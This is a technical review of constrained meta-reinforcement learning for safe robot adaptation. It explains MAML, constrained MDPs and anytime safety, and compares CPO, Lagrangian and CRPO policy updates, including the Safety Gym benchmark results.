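# Constrained gradient-based meta-learning for safe adaptation in reinforcement learning

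## Adapting to a new task under a cost limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. Constrained gradient-based meta-learning methods train a starting policy on many related tasks, so that a few small updates turn it into a good policy for a new task. They also limit some measure of harm, such as the number of collisions. A typical use would be a robot that has been trained in simulation and must then adjust to a particular building, load or floor surface without too many collisions.

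Constrained meta-learning combines meta-learning, or learning to learn, which makes adaptation fast, with constrained reinforcement learning, which treats safety as a condition a policy must meet, separate from its reward. The two are hard to combine because an agent learns about a new task by acting in it with a policy that is not yet right for that task. A method that ends with a safe policy may therefore have run several unsafe ones first.

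### Policies, rewards and costs

At each moment the agent is in some state. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each available action in that state. The agent acts, moves to a new state and receives a reward, and one run from beginning to end is an episode. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual measure of a policy is its expected return:

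$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here τ is an episode produced by π, $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Policy-gradient methods improve θ by local search. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and uses them to estimate the gradient $\nabla J_R(\theta)$, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the return fastest. It then takes a step in that direction and repeats the process. In the basic form of the method, the estimate holds only for the policy that produced the episodes, so every step needs a fresh batch of real episodes.

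Nothing in $J_R$ keeps the agent from breaking things on the way to a reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of an industrial arm learning to assemble a new product, which could damage itself or the plant, or hurt people working nearby. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward, but would then have to fix in advance how much reward one accident is worth. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. It adds a cost function C, which assigns a cost to each step, and a limit d. The expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ has the same form as the expected return, with costs in place of rewards, and the problem becomes

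$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

When there are several cost functions, each has its own limit. A policy is feasible if it respects all the limits, and its safety margin for each cost is how far its expected cost lies below the limit.

The designer decides what counts as a cost. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions two common choices, a signal that is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and a continuous function of the distance to the edge of the safe region. With the 0-or-1 signal, $J_C$ is the expected discounted number of unsafe steps. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts about 0.13 times as much as one at the start.

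In the meta-learning setting, each task $i$ is a CMDP with its own reward, cost and limit, and the goal is to find a policy $\pi$ that maximises $J_{R,i}(\pi)$ subject to $J_{C,i}(\pi)\le d_i$. In *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues, 2024), all tasks have the same dynamics, but rewards and costs differ. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) also lets physical properties such as friction and joint damping vary between tasks.

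### Model-agnostic meta-learning

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) explains the purpose of meta-learning with the example of a robot cook. Every kitchen has a different layout, and training the robot from scratch in a customer's home would be slow and possibly dangerous. Training it in one kitchen and fine-tuning it in the next is better, but the initial training isn't designed to prepare it for fine-tuning. Meta-learning trains the robot in many kitchens so that it learns to adapt to new ones.

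The method that most constrained work builds on is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced for supervised and reinforcement learning alike. It has two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary policy-gradient learning on one task, starting from shared parameters θ:

$$\theta'_i=\theta+\alpha\nabla J_i(\theta)$$

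where $J_i$ is the expected return on task i and α is a step size. The policy with parameters θ is the meta-policy, and the policy with parameters $\theta'_i$ is the adapted policy for task i. The outer loop then chooses θ so that the adapted policies do well on average:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_i\left[J_i(\theta'_i)\right]=\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_i\left[J_i\big(\theta+\alpha\nabla J_i(\theta)\big)\right]$$

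A good θ is one from which a single adaptation step produces a good policy. Before that step, θ may perform poorly on every task, because this objective does not include the meta-policy's own return.

In each round of meta-training, the program samples a set of tasks. On each task, it runs the meta-policy for a batch of episodes, estimates the gradient and computes $\theta'_i$. It then runs the adapted policy for a second batch to measure how well the step worked, and updates θ using the second batches from all the tasks. Meta-testing uses only the inner loop. On an unseen task, the agent starts from θ and takes one or more policy-gradient steps.

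Finn and colleagues tried this on a point moving to unknown goals in a plane and on two simulated robots, a planar "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", which had to run at a given speed or in a given direction. Each gradient step used 20 episodes in most of the robot tasks and 40 in the ant's forward-or-backward task. Policies that started from MAML's parameters performed well within two or three steps, much better than those that started from random parameters or from pretraining on all the tasks together, which was sometimes worse than a random start.

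The outer loop is harder to compute than the inner one. By the chain rule, the gradient for one task is

$$\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta'_i)=\left(I+\alpha\nabla^2 J_i(\theta)\right)\nabla J_i(\theta'_i)$$

where I is the identity matrix and the last gradient is taken at the adapted parameters. The matrix $\nabla^2 J_i(\theta)$, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the return. It enters because θ affects the adapted policy in two ways: it is the point from which the step begins, and it determines the direction of the step. Moving θ changes the slope at θ, and second derivatives measure how a slope changes. The policy networks in Finn and colleagues' experiments have two hidden layers of 100 units, so more than 10,000 parameters, and a full Hessian would have more than 100 million entries. Software avoids writing it out by computing only its product with a vector. First-order variants,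 common in later constrained methods, drop the term and treat the bracket as I.

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, the parameters θ also determine which episodes are in the first batch, and so how informative the inner gradient is. Beck and colleagues derive the extra meta-gradient terms that account for this, which reward the meta-policy for actions that lead to better updates later. Many implementations omit these terms. This biases the meta-gradient, but the complete version is often so noisy that the bias does less harm than the noise would.

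### Why the first batch can be unsafe

MAML as described does not account for cost, so it can produce unsafe policies. Adding a cost limit to the outer loop seems the natural fix, and its effect depends considerably on which policies the limit applies to.

In a toy case, a policy is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the position where a robot stops. The goal is at 1 in task A and at −1 in task B, and the two tasks are equally likely. The return is minus half the squared distance to the goal. Both tasks have a hazard at 0. The expected cost is 10(1 − |θ|), and the limit is 5. With a step size of 0.5, one gradient step moves θ halfway to the goal.

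MAML's best starting point is θ = 0, by symmetry. One step takes the robot to 0.5 in task A and to −0.5 in task B. Both adapted policies have an expected cost of 5, which is within the limit, so constraining only the adapted policies would not rule out this starting point. But the meta-policy puts the robot on the hazard, with a cost of 10, twice the limit. The agent must run that policy for a whole batch on every new task before its first update.

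Adaptation can also break the limit when it starts from a feasible policy. Suppose the robot begins at 0.6, where the cost is 4, and the task turns out to be B. The first step takes it to −0.2, where the cost is 8, and the second to −0.6, where the cost is 4 again. Only the middle policy exceeds the limit, but the agent has to run it to collect a new batch of episodes for the second step.

Beck and colleagues describe the same issue in terms of the objective. Meta-learning methods differ in how many early episodes they exclude from the score. If the score starts with the first episode, the agent has to behave well from the outset. MAML usually counts only the last policy that the inner loop produces, so the agent can explore before then without affecting the score. They note that this allows more risk-taking, which is an advantage where exploration is harmless. They also describe a weakness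 of gradient-based adaptation. Each gradient estimate needs whole episodes, and usually many of them, so a robot cook may touch a hot stove several times before it learns not to. A method that reacts at every step, for example with a recurrent network that remembers the episode so far, could learn after one touch. Gradient-based methods, however, can still make progress on tasks unlike those in training, given enough data.

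Daaboul and colleagues compared four starting points for fine-tuning on 106 simulated mobile-robot tasks with a cost limit of 5: random parameters, a policy pretrained with a constrained algorithm, a MAML meta-policy, and a meta-policy from their own constrained version of MAML. They used the same fine-tuning algorithm each time, and it took the cost limit into account. The pretrained policy and the ordinary MAML meta-policy both adapted quickly but led to higher costs during fine-tuning, while the constrained meta-policy kept costs close to the limit. So a cost-aware update rule does not make up for an unsafe starting point, at least over the roughly ten updates in their comparison.

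### What a safety guarantee can cover

Papers in this field use "safe" to describe properties of quite different strength. To compare them, we can write $\pi_i^0$ for the meta-policy run on task $i$, and $\pi_i^1,\dots,\pi_i^K$ for the policies after each of $K$ updates.

**Which policies?** The weakest useful promise concerns only the last one, $J_{C,i}(\pi_i^K)\le d_i$. That is enough if adaptation takes place in a simulator or on a closed test site. It is not enough if the robot adapts in someone's kitchen. Ni and Kamgarpour define safe exploration as the property that every policy in the sequence is feasible on the test task:

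$$J_{C,i}(\pi_i^k)\le d_i\quad\text{for all }k=0,1,\dots,K$$

In *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Zhu (2025) call essentially the same property anytime safety, the name used from here on. The meta-policy belongs in the list because the first batch comes from it. In the toy case above, the start at 0 fails this property at k = 0, and the start at 0.6 fails it at k = 1.

Ni and Kamgarpour allow constraint violations during meta-training because they assume it happens in simulation. Daaboul and colleagues want the agent to behave safely during meta-training as well as adaptation. This is more demanding, but it matters if no good simulator exists.

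A method can satisfy a cost limit on average across tasks while exceeding it on an individual task. Suppose the limit is 5 and the method's adapted policies have expected costs of 2 on one task and 8 on another. The average cost is 5, which is within the limit, but the policy for the second task exceeds it by 3.

This is more than a hypothetical worry, because several methods state their constraint in just this form. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure safety over T tasks by the task-averaged constraint violation,

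$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[J_{C,i}(\hat\pi_i)\right]-d_i\right)$$

where $\hat\pi_i$ is the policy that the learning algorithm returns for task i. The terms carry their signs, so in the example they are −3 and +3 and the measure is zero. Counting only the excesses would give 1.5. Larger collections of tasks leave room for worse cases: nine tasks at a cost of 4 offset a tenth at 14. Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, also average over tasks in the outer loop, although their inner loop applies each task's own limit. An average may be acceptable to the operator of a large fleet who pays for total damage. For the owner of the tenth robot it is little comfort.

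Satisfying the constraint on every task is harder than satisfying it on average, and sometimes impossible. Before the first batch, the agent has no data from the new task, so unless it is told which task it faces, it has to start every task with the same meta-policy. Anytime safety on every task therefore requires one policy that is feasible on all of them. Xu and Zhu impose that condition directly in meta-training. Ni and Kamgarpour assume a slightly stronger one, that a single policy has a positive safety margin on every task. The assumption is reasonable where standing still or driving slowly is always safe. It fails if a robot has to go through a corridor whose safe side is the left in one task and the right in another. An average constraint can still have a solution in that case.

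All the constraints so far apply to the average cost over episodes. A policy that has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 50 in the tenth has an expected cost of 5, so it satisfies a limit of 5 just as a policy with a cost of 5 in every episode does. The two may well be equivalent if the cost counts scuffs on a wall, but a cost of 50 might represent one serious crash. Because costs here are not negative, limiting the average also limits how often bad episodes occur. With an expected cost of 5, at most one episode in ten can have a cost of 50 or more, but the limit doesn't control when those episodes happen.

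Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, object to the CMDP formulation mainly because it lets the agent violate safety requirements at particular states. They instead require the agent to stay within the safe region at every step with high probability, taking into account its current beliefs about which task it is in. Setting the limit in a CMDP to zero should have a similar effect, because non-negative costs can average zero only if they are practically always zero. However, no policy then has a positive safety margin, so guarantees that assume one no longer apply.

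A proof may assume that the algorithm knows the true expected cost of a policy, or the true advantage of each action (how much more reward or cost the action brings than the policy's average action in that state). A robot must estimate these from a batch of episodes. Suppose the cost limit is 5 and a policy causes a crash costing 50 in 15% of its episodes, for an expected cost of 7.5. In a batch of 20 episodes, the number in most of the MAML robot experiments, two crashes or fewer will occur about 40% of the time. The measured average will then be 5 or less, and an algorithm that relied on it would accept an infeasible policy. Guarantees that account for sampling error therefore hold only with high probability, and they need either more episodes or a margin below the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour make this distinction when they observe that Xu and Zhu's guarantee for the whole course of adaptation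 assumes that the test task is known. In Ni and Kamgarpour's own setting, the agent learns about the test task only by running policies in it.

A batch of episodes measures the cost of the policy that collected it, but anytime safety requires the agent to use those episodes to estimate the cost of its next policy before running it. Achiam and colleagues identify this as the practical obstacle even with a single task, because estimating one policy's cost from another policy's data is known to be difficult. They keep the next policy close to the current one so that the old data remain reasonably informative about what the new policy will do.

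## 2017 to 2021: safe policy updates for a single task

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers developed three ways of updating a policy under a cost limit that were later used in meta-learning. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Cho and Sun use for their inner loop, solves a small constrained problem at every step. Lagrangian methods, which Daaboul and colleagues draw on, subtract a weighted cost penalty from the reward and adjust the weight during training. Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), which Khattar and colleagues run on each task, updates the policy to raise reward when cost is within the limit and to lower cost when it isn't. Researchers designed all three for long training on one task, with hundreds of updates or more.

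### Predicting the cost of the next policy

CPO rests on an exact formula for the difference between the expected costs of two policies. Let π be the current policy, which has collected a batch of episodes, and π′ a candidate to replace it. If $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the cost advantage of action a in state s under π, then

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

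where $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that π′ visits, with later visits discounted. This is the performance-difference identity, and it holds for reward as well.

The identity comes from a sum in which most terms cancel. Let $V_C(s)$ be the expected discounted cost of following π from state s. The advantage of a step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ with cost $C_t$ is, on average, $C_t+\gamma V_C(s_{t+1})-V_C(s_t)$. When these terms are discounted and added along an episode of π′, every value of $V_C$ except the first cancels. The sum is therefore the episode's total discounted cost minus $V_C(s_0)$, which averages to $J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)$ over episodes.

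The old batch supplies most of what the formula needs. The agent can estimate the advantages from it, and can weight each old action by $\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$ to allow for the different choices π′ would make. But the batch contains only the states that π visited. A robot that starts turning left where it used to turn right will enter rooms that are not in its data. CPO uses the old states anyway, which gives an approximation known as a surrogate:

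$$L_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

At π′ = π the surrogate equals the true expected cost and has the same gradient, so it is accurate for small enough changes. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on its error for larger ones:

$$J_C(\pi')\le L_C(\pi')+\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)}$$

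Here $\bar D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the action choices of π′ lie from those of π, averaged over the old states. The constant $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest value, over all states, of $|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)]|$, which is the most the expected cost can change if π′ chooses a single action and π then takes over. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because costs add up over the episode and because small changes in behaviour also add up, carrying the agent further from the states in its batch.

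This inequality leads to a safe update. The algorithm maximises a similar lower bound on the new policy's return, the reward surrogate minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}}$, while keeping the upper bound on cost at or below d. For a single task with exactly known advantages, this provides anytime safety, because if the first policy is feasible, every later one is too, and the return never falls.

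Unfortunately, the steps are tiny. With γ = 0.99 and $\varepsilon_C$ = 0.1, the coefficient in front of the square root is about 1,400. If the current policy has an expected cost of 20 and the limit is 25, the KL divergence can be at most $(5/1400)^2$, or about 0.000013, even when the surrogate predicts no rise in cost. Achiam and colleagues used 0.01 in their experiments, which is almost 800 times larger. The steps get even smaller as the policy approaches the limit.

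### The step that CPO takes

CPO drops the penalties to allow larger steps. It maximises the reward surrogate subject to two conditions, $L_C(\pi')\le d$ and $\bar D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)\le\delta$. The second condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the surrogates to be usable.

For a neural network even this problem is too hard to solve exactly, so CPO simplifies it around the current parameters $\theta_k$:

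$$\max_\theta\ g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta$$

The vectors g and b are the gradients of the reward objective and the cost, and $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the current excess over the limit, which is negative if the policy's cost is below the limit. Linear approximations replace the reward objective and the cost. The KL divergence needs a quadratic approximation because its value and gradient are both zero at $\theta_k$, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives.

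The solution has the form

$$\theta=\theta_k+\frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$$

where λ sets the length of the step and ν is the Lagrange multiplier, or price, on cost. With a single cost limit, a formula gives both numbers. The program never inverts H, which would be far too expensive for a large network. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with vectors.

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix, and δ = 0.5, so the trust region is a circle of radius 1. The reward gradient is (3, 4) and the cost gradient is (1, 0), so only the first parameter affects cost. Without a cost limit, the best step is (0.6, 0.8), which raises the predicted reward by 5 and the predicted cost by 0.6.

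If the policy is only 0.2 below the cost limit, CPO steps to (0.2, 0.98) instead. The predicted cost then lands exactly on the limit, the reward still rises by 4.5, and the multiplier ν is 2.2. If the policy is already 0.5 over the limit, the step is (−0.5, 0.87), which removes the excess and raises the reward by 2.0, with ν at 5.3. CPO recomputes ν for each update, so ν can jump from 2.2 to 5.3 between one update and the next.

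If the policy is 1.5 over the limit, no point in the circle brings it back, and the problem has no solution. CPO then ignores reward and takes a recovery step, which lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows:

$$\theta=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

In the example this is (−1, 0). It cuts the excess from 1.5 to 0.5 and loses 3 in reward.

A backtracking line search follows either kind of step. It evaluates the surrogate cost and the KL divergence at the proposed parameters, without the linear and quadratic approximations, and shrinks the step until it passes both checks. Because it uses the old batch and does not run the new policy, it can correct errors from the simplified problem, but not errors from using the old states or an unrepresentative batch. Cho and Sun reused the linearised problem, the line search and the recovery step when they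 made CPO the inner loop of a meta-learning method.

### How far CPO can exceed the limit

Without the penalty, the new policy can exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues bound the excess by setting the KL divergence to its maximum, δ:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This bound is the basis for describing CPO as nearly satisfying its constraints at every iteration, but it can be too loose to exclude any policy. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and $\varepsilon_C$ = 0.1, the numerator is about 0.014 and the denominator is 0.0001, so the permitted excess is about 140. If the cost of each step is at most 1, the discounted cost of an episode is at most 1/(1−γ) = 100, so even a policy that incurred the maximum cost at every step would satisfy the bound. At γ = 0.995, the value in the original experiments, the permitted excess is about 560 and the largest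 possible cost is 200.

The value of 0.1 for $\varepsilon_C$ is illustrative, not extreme. It means that in some state, one action by the new policy changes the expected cost by a tenth of a single unsafe step. At γ = 0.99, the permitted excess drops below 100 only when $\varepsilon_C$ is under about 0.07. Smaller policy changes also tend to make $\varepsilon_C$ smaller, but it is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never seen, so it cannot be measured from any batch of episodes.

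The bound is also a worst case, and actual policies may come nowhere near it. It shows how the risk grows with the step size and the length of the horizon, but it can't be used to certify a robot as safe. Experiments are needed to determine whether CPO keeps to its limits in practice.

### The first experiments with CPO

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on five combinations of simulated robot and task. In the Circle tasks, a point mass, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid earns reward for running around a wide circle, but incurs a cost for each step outside a strip narrower than the circle. In the Gather tasks, the point mass or the ant earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The limits on cost ranged from 0.1 to 10 per episode.

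CPO kept costs close to the limit in all five cases, and almost exactly on it in the two with the point mass. The main comparison was with a Lagrangian method that used equivalent trust-region steps. The Lagrangian method usually reached a feasible policy eventually, but corrected too much or too little along the way. In Ant-Circle it roughly satisfied the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and costs rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within its limit but substantially reduced the reward.

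Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the ant in the Circle task ignored the safe region and incurred very large costs. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

CPO's success here comes with caveats. In four of the five cases, Achiam and colleagues built in a safety margin by adding to the true cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. The algorithm constrained this inflated cost, which is also what the published learning curves show. Without the margin, CPO slightly exceeded the limit on the true cost.

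The batches were also large, at 50,000 or 100,000 steps per update, which is at least 200 episodes in Ant-Circle and more than 3,000 in Point-Gather. The MAML experiments used 20 or 40 episodes per gradient step, and estimates of b and c from so few episodes would be less reliable.

### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by subtracting a price for any cost above the limit:

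$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)=J_R(\theta)-\lambda\left(J_C(\theta)-d\right)$$

(λ is now the price on cost.) The algorithm looks for the parameters θ that maximise this expression and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 that minimises it, by alternating between two updates. The policy takes a gradient step that raises $J_R-\lambda J_C$ at the current price. The price then moves according to the measured cost:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\left(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\theta_k)-d)\right)$$

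Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can supply the policy step. TRPO-Lagrangian uses trust region policy optimization, whose step is essentially the CPO step without the cost constraint. PPO-Lagrangian uses proximal policy optimization, which requires less computation and needs only first derivatives. It keeps the new policy near the old one by simpler means, such as stopping an update early once the two differ too much.

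CPO also uses a multiplier, but computes a new one from each batch. A Lagrangian method carries its multiplier from one update to the next, so the multiplier reflects the whole history of violations and can be wrong for the current policy. Suppose the limit is 25, α is 0.1, the multiplier starts at 0, and three successive policies have costs of 35, 30 and 25. The multiplier rises to 1.0, then to 1.5, and stays there, so it is at its highest when the violation has ended. Updates continue to sacrifice reward to reduce cost, and the multiplier comes down only after costs have been below the limit for a while. It may then fall too far, and costs rise again.

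*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) used control theory to explain why constraint violations can oscillate during training with a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control. Poorly tuned integral controllers can produce oscillations in which the response trails the error by a quarter of a cycle, and Stooke and colleagues found this pattern in training. In continuous time, the policy and multiplier updates together follow the equation of an oscillator, like a weight on a spring. The curvature of the reward and cost functions damps the oscillations, but this damping may be weak, in which case they take longer to die out.

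Their remedy adds the other two terms of a standard PID controller to the multiplier's running total. One is proportional to the current violation, so it acts at once and disappears when the violation does. The other depends on how fast the cost is changing and raises the penalty while costs are still climbing. On a task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons under a cost limit of 200, the ordinary method oscillated throughout training, while the modified one reduced the oscillations and had far fewer violations.

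Lagrangian methods provably converge to an optimal feasible policy under certain assumptions. However, the guarantee covers only the policy at the end of a long training process, not the ones the agent runs along the way. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) also raises this objection. Stooke and colleagues add that the proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many infeasible policies before the multiplier takes full effect. An inner loop of a few steps may finish before that happens.

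Oscillation has remained a problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a widely recognised difficulty even for methods with a single multiplier, and adds a quadratic penalty that responds immediately to violations. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that the controller of Stooke and colleagues depends heavily on settings that rarely transfer between tasks. Their controller continuously estimates and cancels the disturbances that drive costs away from the target. It reduced the rate of violations by up to 74% on a set of benchmark tasks.

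Part of that improvement comes from not enforcing the limit at first. Zhang and colleagues' controller uses a target that starts at the policy's current cost and moves smoothly down to d, because sudden enforcement causes overshoot. This is sensible in a simulator, but a robot adapting in a real building would, by design, exceed the limit during the first updates.

### A reversal in Safety Gym

The first large comparison contradicted the results of 2017. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO and the two Lagrangian methods on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The robots were a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo". Each of the 18 test environments rearranges its obstacles at random for every episode, so an agent can't memorise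 a safe route. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps. Each unsafe step added a cost of 1, and the limit on the total undiscounted cost was 25 per episode.

The table gives averages over all 18 environments, as fractions of the result for ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. The excess is how far the final policy's cost is above the limit. The cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Final excess over the limit | Cost rate in training |
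|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no cost limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. Achiam co-wrote both studies, so a rival team's poor implementation does not explain the result.

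Other differences may have contributed, but the experiments do not separate the causes. Ray and colleagues left out the learned failure predictor that had given CPO a safety margin in 2017. Their batches held 30 episodes for the point and the car and 60 for Doggo, compared with at least 50 and sometimes thousands in the earlier work, and the random layouts make each episode less representative. They also tuned the algorithms by hand, used three random seeds per environment, and warn that none of the results shows the best an algorithm could do.

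The Lagrangian methods kept costs low but lost most of the reward. On the Doggo tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian reached about 5% of PPO's return and PPO-Lagrangian reached none of it. CPO reached 55%, but at the end of training it exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did. So no algorithm learned to walk both usefully and safely. The Lagrangian methods did better with the point robot, where TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of PPO's return and barely exceeded the limit.

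These figures are averages, so they don't show how many of the policies run in training were feasible. Ray and colleagues note that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one. They also point out that none of the algorithms they compared stores past experience for reuse, so an agent has to keep having accidents to keep learning how to avoid them.

### CRPO: one objective at a time

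*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) removed the multiplier. At each iteration, the algorithm estimates the current policy's expected cost under every cost function. If all the estimates are at or below their limits plus a small tolerance η, it takes one step to increase reward, ignoring the constraints. Otherwise, it picks one of the violated constraints and takes one step to reduce that cost, ignoring reward. Either step can use any standard policy update.

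CRPO returns to maximising reward as soon as the estimated cost is within tolerance. A Lagrangian method can keep lowering cost long after the violation has ended, because its multiplier takes time to return to zero. CRPO has no multiplier, so it doesn't need an initial value or step size for one. It can also start from an infeasible policy.

But CRPO doesn't check whether a step will exceed the limit before taking it. In the two-parameter example above, with a margin of 0.2, CPO's step would land on the limit. CRPO would take the full reward step of (0.6, 0.8) and end up 0.4 over. If the tolerance were 0.1, the next step would be (−1, 0), which would bring the cost to 0.6 below the limit, and then the cycle would repeat. Smaller steps give smaller swings, but CRPO by design still runs some policies that exceed the limit.

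The output of CRPO is also unusual. It keeps a list of all the policies whose estimated costs were within tolerance, and at the end picks one of them at random. For a problem with finite numbers of states |S| and actions |A|, Xu and colleagues proved that after T iterations, with high probability, both the shortfall in reward and the excess in cost of the chosen policy are on average at most of the order of

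$$\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt{T}}$$

This guarantee is global because the shortfall is measured against the best feasible policy. It holds from any starting point, even though the problem is not convex. According to Xu and colleagues, no earlier method without multipliers had a global guarantee.

The theorem's bound on cost follows almost directly from how the list is built. Every policy on the list had an estimated cost of at most d + η, so its true cost can exceed d by at most η plus the estimation error. The theorem does not apply to policies with higher estimated costs because they never enter the list, but the agent still ran each of them to collect data. If the starting policy is very unsafe, the agent could run many such policies before one qualifies.

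The guarantee also becomes useful only after a great many updates. With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, and assuming the constant omitted from the formula is 1, the bound is 20,000/√T. After ten updates it is above 6,000, although the discounted cost in this problem can't exceed 100. It falls to 1 only after 400 million updates. Each update also requires a long series of smaller steps to estimate costs accurately. For adaptation in a handful of updates, the theorem is no more informative than the bound for CPO.

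For policies that are neural networks with one hidden layer, Xu and colleagues proved a similar result with an additional error that shrinks as the network gets wider. The error falls roughly with the eighth root of the width, so halving it takes a network about 256 times as wide. With CRPO, the excess in cost falls with the square root of T, whereas the best rate they cite for a Lagrangian method is the fourth root. Cutting the excess to a tenth would take 100 times as many iterations with CRPO and 10,000 times as many with the Lagrangian method.

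Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control problems with two cost limits each. In Cartpole, an agent balances a pole on a cart while keeping out of certain areas and avoiding large angles. In Acrobot, it swings up a two-link arm without applying torque when the links move in prohibited directions. Both CRPO and the Lagrangian baseline used TRPO for the policy steps, and the baseline's multiplier used the best step size they could find. Over ten seeds, CRPO brought costs below their limits much sooner than the baseline, then kept them almost exactly at the limits while earning higher reward. The baseline ended with feasible policies but tended to enforce the limits too strictly or not strictly enough. CRPO was also much less sensitive to its tolerance than the baseline was to its step size.

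These problems are far easier than those in Safety Gym, so the experiments don't show how well CRPO would do on the tasks where CPO failed. Following the limit closely also helps reward, but a policy with no margin becomes infeasible with the slightest error.

### Starting above the limit

Ray and colleagues also suggested using Safety Gym to test how quickly an agent trained in an environment with few hazards adapts to the safety requirements of one with many. Such an agent may well start above the limit, and so can a meta-policy on a new task, so it matters how an update rule handles a policy that starts above it.

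CRPO and the Lagrangian methods can start from a policy that violates the constraint. From such a policy, CPO's main step may have no solution, and its recovery step then sacrifices reward until the policy can meet the limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) addresses this by first taking a step to increase reward and then projecting the result onto the set of policies that satisfy the constraint, so that each update has a solution.

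Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, return to the problem. They argue that trust-region methods often produce infeasible policies during training for two reasons, bad starting points and approximation errors. Their algorithm, FCPO, keeps the trust region but replaces the hard cost constraint with a penalty on the predicted excess:

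$$\max_{\pi'}\ L_R(\pi')-\sigma\max\left(0,\ L_C(\pi')-d\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\bar D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)\le\delta$$

where $L_R$ is the surrogate for reward. Every policy in the trust region is now an admissible answer, so the problem always has a solution. The penalty is exact, which means that if the weight σ is at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier of the original problem, and that problem has a solution, both problems give the same answer.

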